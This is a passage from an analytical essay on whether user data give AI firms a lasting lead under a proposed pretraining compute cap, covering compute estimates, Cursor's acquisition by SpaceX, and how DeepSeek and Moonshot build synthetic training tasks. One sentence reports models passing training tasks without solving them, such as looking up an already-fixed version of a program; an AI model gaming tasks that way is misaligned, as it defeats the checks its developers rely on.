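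An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of base model changes could matter. Suppose user data add 4 points a year to an incumbent's lead, and a quarter of the lead carries over to each new base model. If the base model changes every year, the lead just before each change settles at 4/(1 − 0.25), or about 5 points. If it changes every three years, that lead settles at 12/(1 − 0.25), or 16 points.

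A pretraining cap would slow this turnover of base models without ending it. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a given amount of compute become more capable over time as algorithms and data improve, so firms under a cap would still have a reason to train new ones. That reason would be weaker than it is today, because a strict cap would rule out large increases in compute. In May 2026, for example, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

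### When a shared ceiling lets entrants catch up

The calculation about turnover assumes that user data keep adding 4 points every year, which a ceiling on post-training would prevent.

Khatri and colleagues' curve shows how an entrant could catch up. Suppose two firms start from the same base model and have the same ceiling, but the incumbent has always done ten times as much post-training. For simplicity, let B be 1. When the entrant reaches the midpoint M, it has 50% of the possible gain and the incumbent has 91%, a gap of 41 points. Once both have increased their post-training tenfold, they have 91% and 99%, a gap of 8 points. After another tenfold increase, the gap is less than 1 point.

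On the same curve, the gap widens early on. When the entrant has done a hundredth of the training needed to reach the midpoint, it has 1% of the gain and the incumbent has 9%. The lead grows from 8 points to a peak of about 52, when the entrant has done roughly a third of the training needed to reach the midpoint, and then shrinks. A cap would therefore help entrants catch up only if post-training were already past that peak, or if the cap lasted long enough for firms to pass it.

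Published results don't show that products are close to the limit of what post-training can add to a base model. Meta made one of its largest gains in engagement with the fourteenth version of its character model, which still used the same base as earlier versions. Cursor's Composer 2 scored higher on benchmarks than its base model, Kimi K2.5, and Composer 2.5, built on the same base, scored higher still. But Cursor's gains took a great deal of compute, and none of these results show how much more either company's base model could improve.

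The ceiling also has to be the same for both firms. If more varied data raise it, as the results in He et al. suggest, an incumbent with more kinds of users could settle at a higher level than the entrant. New uses can have a similar effect, because each new kind of task starts both firms near the bottom of another curve.

Learning from a stronger model can also get a firm past the limit that Yue and colleagues found. They tested a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given. Under a cap that let firms keep their existing models, incumbents could use large private models they trained before the cap to teach new, smaller ones. Entrants would have to rely on open models or on what they could learn from incumbents' public products. The incumbents' advantage here would come from past pretraining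 rather than from user data.

### The compute cost of constant updates

How much a firm can do with user data under a cap also depends on which computation the cap counts. Cursor's live training of Composer is a useful example because its updates are so frequent. The company does not publish their compute cost, but a rough estimate needs only three inputs:

- **Model size.** The calculation assumes 32 billion active parameters, the number that the model uses for each token. This matches Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2 and 2.5. Documentation from NVIDIA (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* both list 32 billion active parameters out of a total of one trillion.
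- **Data per update.** Jackson and colleagues mention only "billions of tokens". The calculation assumes 5 billion and uses each token once.
- **Frequency.** It assumes an update every five hours all year, which is the fastest rate that Cursor reports.

By the six-operations rule, one update takes

6 × 32 billion × 5 billion = 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP,

or roughly 10^21. There are 1,752 five-hour periods in a year, so a year of updates takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

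If the real batches contain 2 billion tokens, the annual total falls to 0.7 × 10^24, and if they contain 10 billion, it rises to 3.4 × 10^24. A larger model would also raise the total. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3, which would bring the total to 5.5 × 10^24 at 5 billion tokens per update.

### Three ways to count post-training

The table applies the limits in MIRI's draft agreement to this example, under different counting rules.

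| What the cap counts | Compute that counts | Effect on the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Each post-training run, up to 10^23 FLOP | 10^21 per update | None |
| All post-training together, up to 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 a year | The firm must stop after 104 updates, or about 22 days |
| Pretraining and post-training together, up to 10^24 | Pretraining plus 1.7 × 10^24 a year | The firm must stop within about seven months, or sooner if it used much of the limit on pretraining |
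| Pretraining alone, up to 10^24 | None of the updates | None |

If a cap counts each run separately, Cursor's updates are far below the limit. Each update is also well below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires prior approval. Inspectors might count a year of small updates as one long run, but Cursor would have a good engineering reason for splitting them up, since frequent updates keep its data on-policy.

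A running total would restrict incumbents much more than entrants. A firm with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic could fill only about 17 batches of this size a year, which would take less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP. With an annual limit of 10^23 FLOP, the incumbent would have to cut its 1,752 updates to 104, or two a week, while the entrant could continue as before. The incumbent's lead in number of updates would fall from a hundredfold to sixfold. The incumbent could reduce the effect by training only on its most informative logs.

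The rule would also have to specify when the total resets. If each model had its own allowance, a firm could return to the original base model and start again with a full allowance. The new model would lack whatever it could not relearn from stored logs, so the rule would favour firms that had kept good logs.

Counting the compute that generates training data could favour incumbents. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 5 billion tokens take another 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. An entrant that trains on simulated tasks has to generate those tokens for training, and a strict rule would count that computation, adding a third to the compute for its update. The incumbent generates its tokens while serving customers, and a regulator might not count that as training. Larsen and Dean's proposal avoids this by counting the compute used to serve customers if the company later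 trains on the results.

If the law capped only pretraining, a firm could still make all 1,752 updates. In a year, it could use 70% more compute to learn from users than it was allowed to use for pretraining. At that rate, post-training would be limited by money, user traffic and how far it can improve a fixed base model, rather than by the law.

A cap on pretraining compute would also need a precise definition of pretraining. According to Featherless AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5* (2026), Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pretrain an earlier base model on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that stage alone took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the law counted only a model's first training run, a firm could train up to the limit and then continue the same kind of training under another name.

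Later training can already use more compute than the base model did. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor executive, about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Handy AI puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85% for Composer 2.5. If the base model for Composer 2, Kimi K2.5, took at least 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor's training would have taken at least 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times MIRI's limit for a complete training run.

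Part of that was continued pretraining on code, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes. A law that treated everything after Kimi K2.5 as post-training would not limit this work, but one that defined pretraining as learning to predict large amounts of text would count most of it as pretraining.

Under the second definition, some training on deployment data would count towards the cap. A firm that trained a model to predict the text of its users' coding sessions, as SpaceX reportedly did for Grok 4.5, would use up part of its pretraining allowance. Using the same sessions as tasks for reinforcement learning would not count.

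## What the record of AI firms shows about users and model quality

The market is a cruder test of deployment data's value than an experiment, but a much larger one. If user data gave a decisive advantage, the companies with the most users should tend to have the best models, and their leads should last.

### Reach and test scores

AI companies count their users in different ways. In October 2025, Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app at about the same time, and Meta had claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant, Meta AI, in May 2025. A monthly count includes people who asked a single question, and Meta's includes people who came across the assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram. These figures are more than a year old, but they are enough to distinguish OpenAI, Google and Meta from companies such as Anthropic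 and Moonshot, which had far smaller consumer audiences.

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It rebuilt the index in October 2026, so scores cannot be compared across the two columns below.

| Company | July 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Claude Fable 5.2: highest score |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | GPT-6.2 Astra: about 62 |
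| Google | Below 54 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 57 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5: 54 | Grok 4.6: 31 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 | – |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 32 |

Most of the July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The later scores come mainly from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The DeepSeek score comes from 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It has since released a newer model, Grok 4.7.

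Ranking the companies by number of users would have put the wrong ones at the top and bottom of the July column. Meta had the widest reach but the lowest score of the companies with a listed model, six points behind Moonshot. Anthropic had the highest score with a fraction of OpenAI's consumers. OpenAI fits the theory, since it has a huge audience and came a close second both times.

Comparing seven companies can't show how much user data improve models, though, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Good models attract users, so even a perfect correlation between reach and scores would not prove that user data had improved the models. Meta's low score doesn't prove that user data don't help either, because its models might have been worse without them.

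How long leads last is a better test of whether the gap widens. The research group Epoch AI keeps its own index of model capability, and OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in the meantime, so a strong flywheel should have made OpenAI harder to overtake. (These are leads by single models. A company that replaces its own best model stays in front, so its lead can be longer than any of its models'.)

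Scores also change faster than user numbers can. Google's best model scored 50 on the rebuilt index in late October, and three weeks later its successor scored 60. The number of companies with a model above 50 on the old index rose from two to six between early June and mid-July.

All of this happened without a cap on pretraining compute, so a company that had fallen behind could train a larger base model, as SpaceXAI did. The short leads seen under those conditions are weak evidence of how long a lead would last under a cap that made this illegal.

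### What people use the model for

The rebuilt index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None of its tests measures how pleasant a chatbot is to talk to. If Meta's users taught its models to hold a better conversation, as they did with its AI characters, the models' scores on the index would hardly change. A request for a birthday message in WhatsApp also contains little that would help a model learn to fix software.

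Anthropic's users look more useful by this measure. It has a coding agent, Claude Code, and it says the traffic from software that other companies build on its models is mostly business use. An hour-long session in which an agent repairs a payroll program is much more like the index's tasks than a chat about dinner is. The kind of use therefore explains the contrast between Anthropic and Meta better than the number of users does.

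A company's choice of focus could also explain why its models are strong in the areas where it has many users. A company that decides to concentrate on programming will build programming tasks, hire people who understand them and attract programmers as customers. Its models would then be good at programming, and many of its users would be programmers, even if it never trained on their sessions.

OpenAI's record also doesn't fit this theory well. It has a popular coding agent, Codex, and more users than almost any other firm. Yet *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first across 11 fields, from chip design to law, but was bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field if they are evenly spread, so a result for one field could easily be due to chance. Artificial Analysis found the same model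 strongest in scientific research, though most people ask ChatGPT about other things.

### Whose conversations a company may train on

Even the right kind of user may supply no training data. OpenAI's help page states that it may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. It does not train on data from its business products or its API, the interface through which developers build on its models, unless the organisation opts in, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an anonymous blog post that quotes the page at length.

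In *Which AI assistant?*, the blogger Vonk (2026) compared the privacy and help pages of five assistants in September 2026. The settings below are for personal accounts, and each assistant's settings are the same for free and paying customers.

| Assistant | Training on personal conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user opts out |
| Gemini | On by default for adults |
| Perplexity | On by default |
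| Claude | The user chooses when creating an account |
| Grok | The user can switch it off or on, but the default is unpublished |

All five also have a temporary mode whose conversations can't be used for training. But under ChatGPT's terms, if someone who has opted out of training gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. OpenAI can therefore keep collecting ratings, and the conversations that explain them, from people who thought they had opted out.

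Google also has human reviewers read some Gemini conversations, which it separates from the user's account and keeps for up to three years. Grok's terms allow staff to read conversations to improve the model. Paid annotators who read conversations produced most of the training signal for Meta's characters, so permission to show a conversation to an annotator may be as valuable as permission to train on it.

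The companies don't appear to publish how many people opt out. Vonk's experience suggests the share may be low. He uses these tools every day and had never changed the setting, because he didn't know it existed. In the search experiment, too, most people kept what they already had.

The drop in data volume from a high opt-out rate might hurt a product less than expected. On the hypothetical learning curve used earlier, losing half the data raises a product's shortfall by only 23%. If the same share of an entrant's users opted out, the ratio of the established firm's shortfall to the entrant's would stay the same.

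The business exemption is more serious because it removes a whole category of work. A bank's internal software and a law firm's contracts rarely appear in personal accounts, and He and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would learn most from such unfamiliar environments. An entrant could try to get this data by offering businesses a discount for opting in, though an incumbent could do the same.

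The exemption does not stop a company from studying what its customers do. *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) points out that OpenAI's business contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated data to improve its products. OpenAI has published an analysis of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title and matched with the organisations' financial results. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software, so he has an interest in alarming people, but the point stands. OpenAI can use a table showing that accountants ask mostly about reconciling invoices to decide which synthetic tasks to build, without training on any accountant's words.

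Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a customer's data has been used in training. In September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with AI tools including OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI announced its own solution the day after Buckmaster posted theirs. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped to improve its models. Two days later it said an internal review had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. OpenAI needed an investigation to reach that conclusion, which suggests that even the company cannot always easily tell whether data from a customer's session has reached a training set.

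### SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the clearest case of an AI developer acquiring another company's users. SpaceXAI had a chatbot and many chips, but Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes it as "long stuck in AI's second tier". Cursor had a popular code editor and years of data on how programmers work.

According to Cursor (2026), the acquisition began in April 2026, when SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership to train models. They released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, on July 8, when Cursor was still what The Information called a "soon-to-be subsidiary". The purchase closed on August 14. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, gives the price as $60 billion.

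According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering both existing software and programmers' work with agents. Unlike Composer's live training, this training does not need fresh data. Two trillion tokens would fill 400 of the five-billion-token batches estimated earlier, enough for nearly three months of updates at Cursor's fastest pace. A company that has recorded sessions for years can therefore have training data that a newcomer lacks, even if each session stopped being useful as live feedback within hours.

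Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. On a separate index of coding agents, Grok 4.5 scored 76, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. It used 1.9 million tokens per task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Fable 5.

The newsletter Handy AI collected further scores:

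| Test | Grok 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 64.7% | 69.2% | 80.4% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 53% | – | 70% |
| AutomationBench-AA (simulated office work) | 51.4% | 48.5% | 48.6% |

When SpaceXAI itself ran an earlier version of DeepSWE, Grok 4.5 scored 62%, nine points more than on the independent run. Handy AI nevertheless treated Grok 4.5 as the first evidence that the best data about how developers work can partly substitute for the best model.

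### What else changed in Grok 4.5

The trouble with that conclusion is that SpaceXAI changed nearly everything at once.

Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 started from a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and that Cursor's data was added during "supplemental training", according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). That base model was three times as large as the one it replaced, which had 0.5 trillion parameters. If both activate the same share of their parameters for each token, the larger one needs three times as much compute to train on the same text.

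SpaceXAI had that compute to spare. It trained Grok 4.5 on the same pool of chips it leases to Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Few companies with large amounts of user data could have made equal use of that data.

The training tasks were also new. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the answer, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment around it. Cursor estimates that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers several months to build. The environments covered finance, law and data science as well as programming, and the general training data included research papers and scientific problems.

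SpaceXAI's models had also been improving quickly before the partnership produced anything. Grok 4.3 scored 321 points higher than Grok 4.20 on a test of office work that Artificial Analysis (2026) scores with chess-style ratings. At that gap, the newer model should win about 86% of head-to-head comparisons with the older one.

Grok 4.5's results are some evidence against programmers' sessions being the main cause of its gains. If they had been, the model should have outperformed its rivals most at programming. Instead, it beat both Claude models at simulated office work and lost to both at software engineering on SWE-Bench Pro. The sessions might have taught it to use tools in general, which would also help with office work. But a larger base model and a broader set of tasks explain the pattern more simply.

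The model's knowledge changed as one would expect from a larger model. On a set of factual questions, its share of correct answers rose from 35% to 52%. Among the questions it didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer rose from 25% to 54%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 16% of all questions to 26%. Artificial Analysis says this combination is common when models grow.

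Its low token use is more plausibly an effect of user data, since programmers dislike waiting and that would be visible in their session logs. But a cost penalty like the one Cognition used for SWE-2 can also reduce token use, without any user logs.

The training set for Grok 4.5 also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's source code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor could not tell how large the advantage was, so it left the benchmark out of the announcement and removed the code from the data for later models. Any company that builds both its tests and its training data from its own work runs this risk, and outsiders have little chance of noticing the overlap.

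Cursor's customers could choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so records of their sessions can contain those models' plans, code and corrections. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by an analyst at the market research company IDC, notes that such output would be valuable for training Grok. Nobody has accused Cursor of misusing it. But if any did enter the training data, part of what Grok 4.5 learned from "users" would have come from stronger models, and the case would be weaker evidence of what users contribute.

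To separate these causes, SpaceXAI would have to train a second copy of Grok 4.5 with the Cursor data replaced by an equal amount of public code. It has not published such a comparison.

### The later versions of Grok

Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points, five more than Grok 4.5 on the version of the index then in use. It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and was two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained without owning Cursor, scored just below Grok 4.6.

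Then Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index, and Grok 4.6 dropped to 31 points on Artificial Analysis' page for the model, though the model itself had not changed. The leading models stayed near 60. The new index has longer, harder tasks and more private tests, which developers can't have trained on, accidentally or deliberately. It also leaves out the office-work test where Grok 4.6 had come second, behind Opus 5.

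When every leading model passes most of a test, a company that is well behind can look as if it has caught up. Grok 4.6 scored 88% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, in line with the best models. On version 4.0, which has tasks that take several hours, it scored 20%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 58%. The evidence on the value of Cursor's data looked much more favourable in August than in November.

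Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would beat all the models then on the market after more training on what Axios called "a massive trove of SpaceX data". Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the new version's gains to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. These are some of the scores that Cursor published:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
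|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Any advantage that SpaceXAI got from Cursor's records and rivals could not get elsewhere should show up on CursorBench, because the benchmark's tasks come from Cursor's own engineers. But Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 there by more than five points. Grok 4.7 had its clearest lead in legal work and electrical engineering, where a code editor's logs are least useful.

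Anthropic also has coding data, from programmers who use Claude Code, so the comparison can't show how a company with none would do. It does show that owning one of the largest collections of programmers' sessions was not enough to win on tasks of the same kind, even with a great deal of compute.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor

Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff date of November 12, which gave the longest notice OpenAI's contract provided for, and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited a contract that Twitter had broken after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

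IDC explains that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, paying OpenAI directly. The decision removes only the version that Cursor manages and bills, which most people would choose for convenience.

OpenAI's stated worry is about its models' output rather than Cursor's users, but the decision also affects who collects data. A programmer who wants OpenAI's newest model without needing a separate key now has a reason to move to Codex, and their sessions then go to OpenAI. IDC expects the change to strengthen Codex, partly for this reason.

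Cursor had attracted users partly by offering models from competing developers. Once a rival developer owned it, the others had less reason to supply it, so the purchase risked losing some of the traffic that had made Cursor worth buying. Earlier, when OpenAI moved to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude.

Anthropic has kept Claude available in Cursor, and IDC suggests this may be because Anthropic needs SpaceX's chips. If so, Cursor's supply of users depends partly on who controls compute.

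IDC also reports that Grok 4.6 gained "meaningful adoption" among Cursor's users. Cursor includes a generous allowance of Grok in its subscriptions and doubled the allowance for Grok 4.5's first week, so programmers may have chosen it because it cost them less. In that case, what appears to be the last step of a data flywheel would be due more to price and placement than to model quality.

### What $60 billion can reveal

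The purchase price doesn't show how much, if anything, Cursor's user data was worth to SpaceX. SpaceX presumably expected the whole company to be worth at least $60 billion to it. The price covered a widely used editor, its paying customers, a team that knew how to train coding models, and a place to sell Grok to programmers. It may also have included the value of keeping Cursor from a competitor.

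SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on Cursor's records and released it five weeks before the purchase closed, which suggests that the data was a smaller part of the purchase. A partnership was enough to use the existing records, at least between companies that expected to merge. Ownership added control over future sessions, along with the rest of the business.

The price also reflects the buyer's beliefs, which may have been wrong. The two companies began the process in April, months before OpenAI withdrew its models and before the harder tests showed how far Grok 4.6 still was behind the leading models.

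A licence fee for the sessions alone would be more informative. So would the prices of two similar coding companies if only one had the right to train on its customers' work. The difference would show roughly what buyers think that right is worth.

MIRI estimates that a pretraining run at its proposed limit would cost about a million dollars, so the $60 billion price would cover about 60,000 runs. Almost any start-up could afford to train a base model under a cap that low, but it would need an owner like SpaceX to buy an established audience as well.

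## How developers without users obtain training data

A start-up that cannot buy an audience can get training data by paying experts to write tasks and judge answers, buying simulated software for an agent to practise on, generating tasks automatically, or having one AI model play the user for another. Incumbents use these sources too, so an entrant can match them only if data from real users adds little.

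### Paid experts

AI companies used to hire large numbers of unskilled workers to label data and write sample answers. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor, which recruits people for this work, says demand shifted around 2024 to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers.

Experts can write tasks and scoring criteria as well as compare answers. A lawyer, for example, can write a task about a lease, supply the documents, and list what a good answer has to contain. An AI judge can then use that list, called a rubric, to score any number of attempts, including those by later versions of the model, whereas a user's complaint is about a single answer.

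Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that hiring experts is easier than managing them. Contractors may get an AI model to do the work, so someone has to check for this. Task writers also need to know how people really use AI tools. An incumbent can learn this from its logs, while an entrant can hire people who use rival products all day. One interviewee thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code might be a better judge than an AI researcher of what models can't yet do.

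### What training environments cost

Many of these experts now build environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a holiday rentals website, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Purchase | Reported price |
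|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites to train ChatGPT's agent, which would have cost several million dollars. A well-funded start-up could afford that. It could also buy many of the same environments. Vendors charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, so some customers buy non-exclusive access.

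Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments. Very few start-ups could raise $1 billion, though many could raise tens of millions.

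The price of RL tasks may also rise. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that developers will pay more for each task as they use more compute on it, and will move towards elaborate simulations such as a whole online shop. Mechanize sells environments, so it would benefit from higher prices. But its argument makes sense, since it estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute per task, and a badly made $200 task could waste all of that. If a cap on pretraining left post-training compute unlimited, this pressure on prices would continue.

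Buyers can't rely on one large purchase of tasks, because a task is useful only while the model solves it some of the time. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested discarding tasks once the rate reached around 70%. As models improve, incumbents and entrants both have to replace tasks that have become too easy.

Quality is the other difficulty. One researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Models also pass tasks without solving them, for example by looking up a later version of a program where the bug is already fixed. Environment builders told Barber and Denain that preventing this takes many rounds of testing.

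### How DeepSeek made 85,000 tasks

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed accounts of training models without users' prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model built from a base model that was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages and e-books. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to give the best of the solutions it could already produce.

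R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's R1, mixed languages in its reasoning, possibly because its pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English and its reward did not penalise mixing them. DeepSeek's staff could hardly have missed this, even without complaints from users. DeepSeek rewards its later models for keeping to one language.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company extended this approach to agents. It trained them on about 85,000 tasks, using prompts from the internet or generated prompts instead of real users' requests.

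| Type of task | Number | Source of prompts | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Generated | Real |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Internet | Real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Internet | Real |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

DeepSeek already had a popular chatbot, so it had plenty of conversations. That makes its choice stronger evidence, though the choice applied only to agent tasks, not to prompts for ordinary chat.

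To build software repair tasks, DeepSeek searched GitHub for bug reports that it could match with the changes that fixed them. An AI agent installed each program and ran its tests before and after the fix. DeepSeek kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. Because the bug reports came from people who used the software, DeepSeek got real requests without having to serve those users itself.

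The general tasks were almost entirely artificial. To make one about travel, an agent gathered information on hotels, restaurants and attractions and stored it in a database. It then wrote database search tools, a simple task, a solution, and a program to check solutions. Once the solution passed the check, the agent made the task harder and repeated the process.

In one of DeepSeek's tasks, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel or restaurant twice. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must total less than 350 yuan. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a short program can check it. DeepSeek discarded tasks that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

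The model that helped create these tasks solved 12% of a sample on its first attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%. A developer can therefore use its own model, instead of a better one, to write tasks that the model can't yet do reliably.

DeepSeek also tested whether such practice carries over to other software. It trained one copy of its model only on the general tasks, and that copy improved on three tests with tools it had never encountered. An earlier model trained by reinforcement learning only on search and code did not improve on those tests. Varied tasks helped here, as He and colleagues found, and DeepSeek created them without customers.

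The finished model's scores, in percent, were close to those of the leading companies' models at the time:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.1 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.4 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 54.2 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 80.3 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| MCP-Universe (tool use) | 45.9 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
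| MCP-Mark (tool use) | 38.0 | 33.3 | 50.9 | 43.1 |
| Tool-Decathlon (tool use) | 35.2 | 38.6 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| Average | 53 | 54 | 53 | 58 |

DeepSeek says its model has narrower knowledge than its rivals' models because it was trained with less compute. A cap on pretraining compute would reduce that disadvantage, at least against new models.

At the vendors' prices, 85,000 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $170 million. Under a cap as low as MIRI's, an entrant that bought all its tasks would spend far more on them than the roughly $1 million its base model would cost, so being able to generate tasks cheaply would matter a great deal.

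### Tools, tasks and users from a simulator

Moonshot simulated more than DeepSeek did to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025. It collected over 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated more than 20,000 others, for fields from share trading to robot control. It gave different sets of tools to thousands of simulated agents and wrote tasks and rubrics for them. AI models played users with different ways of talking, while a simulator imitated the tools and sometimes made them fail. An AI judge kept only the attempts that satisfied the rubric. *Born To Be Agentic*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that Moonshot did not disclose which models played the users and agents.

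Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks, it did worse than Opus 4 in retail (70.6% against 81.8%) but better in telecoms (65.8% against 57.0%). For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI added reinforcement learning on text and images together, and a system that divides a job among agents working in parallel.

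*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that reports from five Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, describe synthetic data as central to agent training. None of the five released the data, but others have since published similar resources. *Agent World Model* (2026) offers an open program for generating environments, and its creators used it to make 1,000. A university team built *QUEST* (2026), a family of research agents trained on fully synthetic tasks. The largest QUEST model approached or beat closed commercial agents on eight benchmarks.

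Training on simulated examples can also take little compute. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), training on 161,608 of them was enough for a model to score 60 points on τ²-Bench without reinforcement learning. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, one pass over these examples, which contain about 1.3 billion tokens, would take about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1/400 of what MIRI's draft allows for a post-training run.

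Knowing what requests to train on is a harder problem, because these developers lack the logs that let an incumbent see what people want. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a separate family of open models despite the name, instead turns entries from O\*NET, a public American database of what people do in each occupation, into requests an agent might get at work. But a job description leaves out how people phrase a request, what they forget to mention, and which parts of their job they would hand to an AI.

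Some of these developers have also been accused of training on stronger models' outputs. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) found that Kimi K2's tool use resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5's more than any other non-Anthropic model's did. These developers' success therefore does not clearly show that a developer can manage without user data.

### How simulated users differ from people

Cursor trains on data from real programmers partly because simulated ones are unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between real and simulated users in customer service. They recruited 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and gave the same tasks to 31 AI models acting as customers. The same AI agent served both groups.

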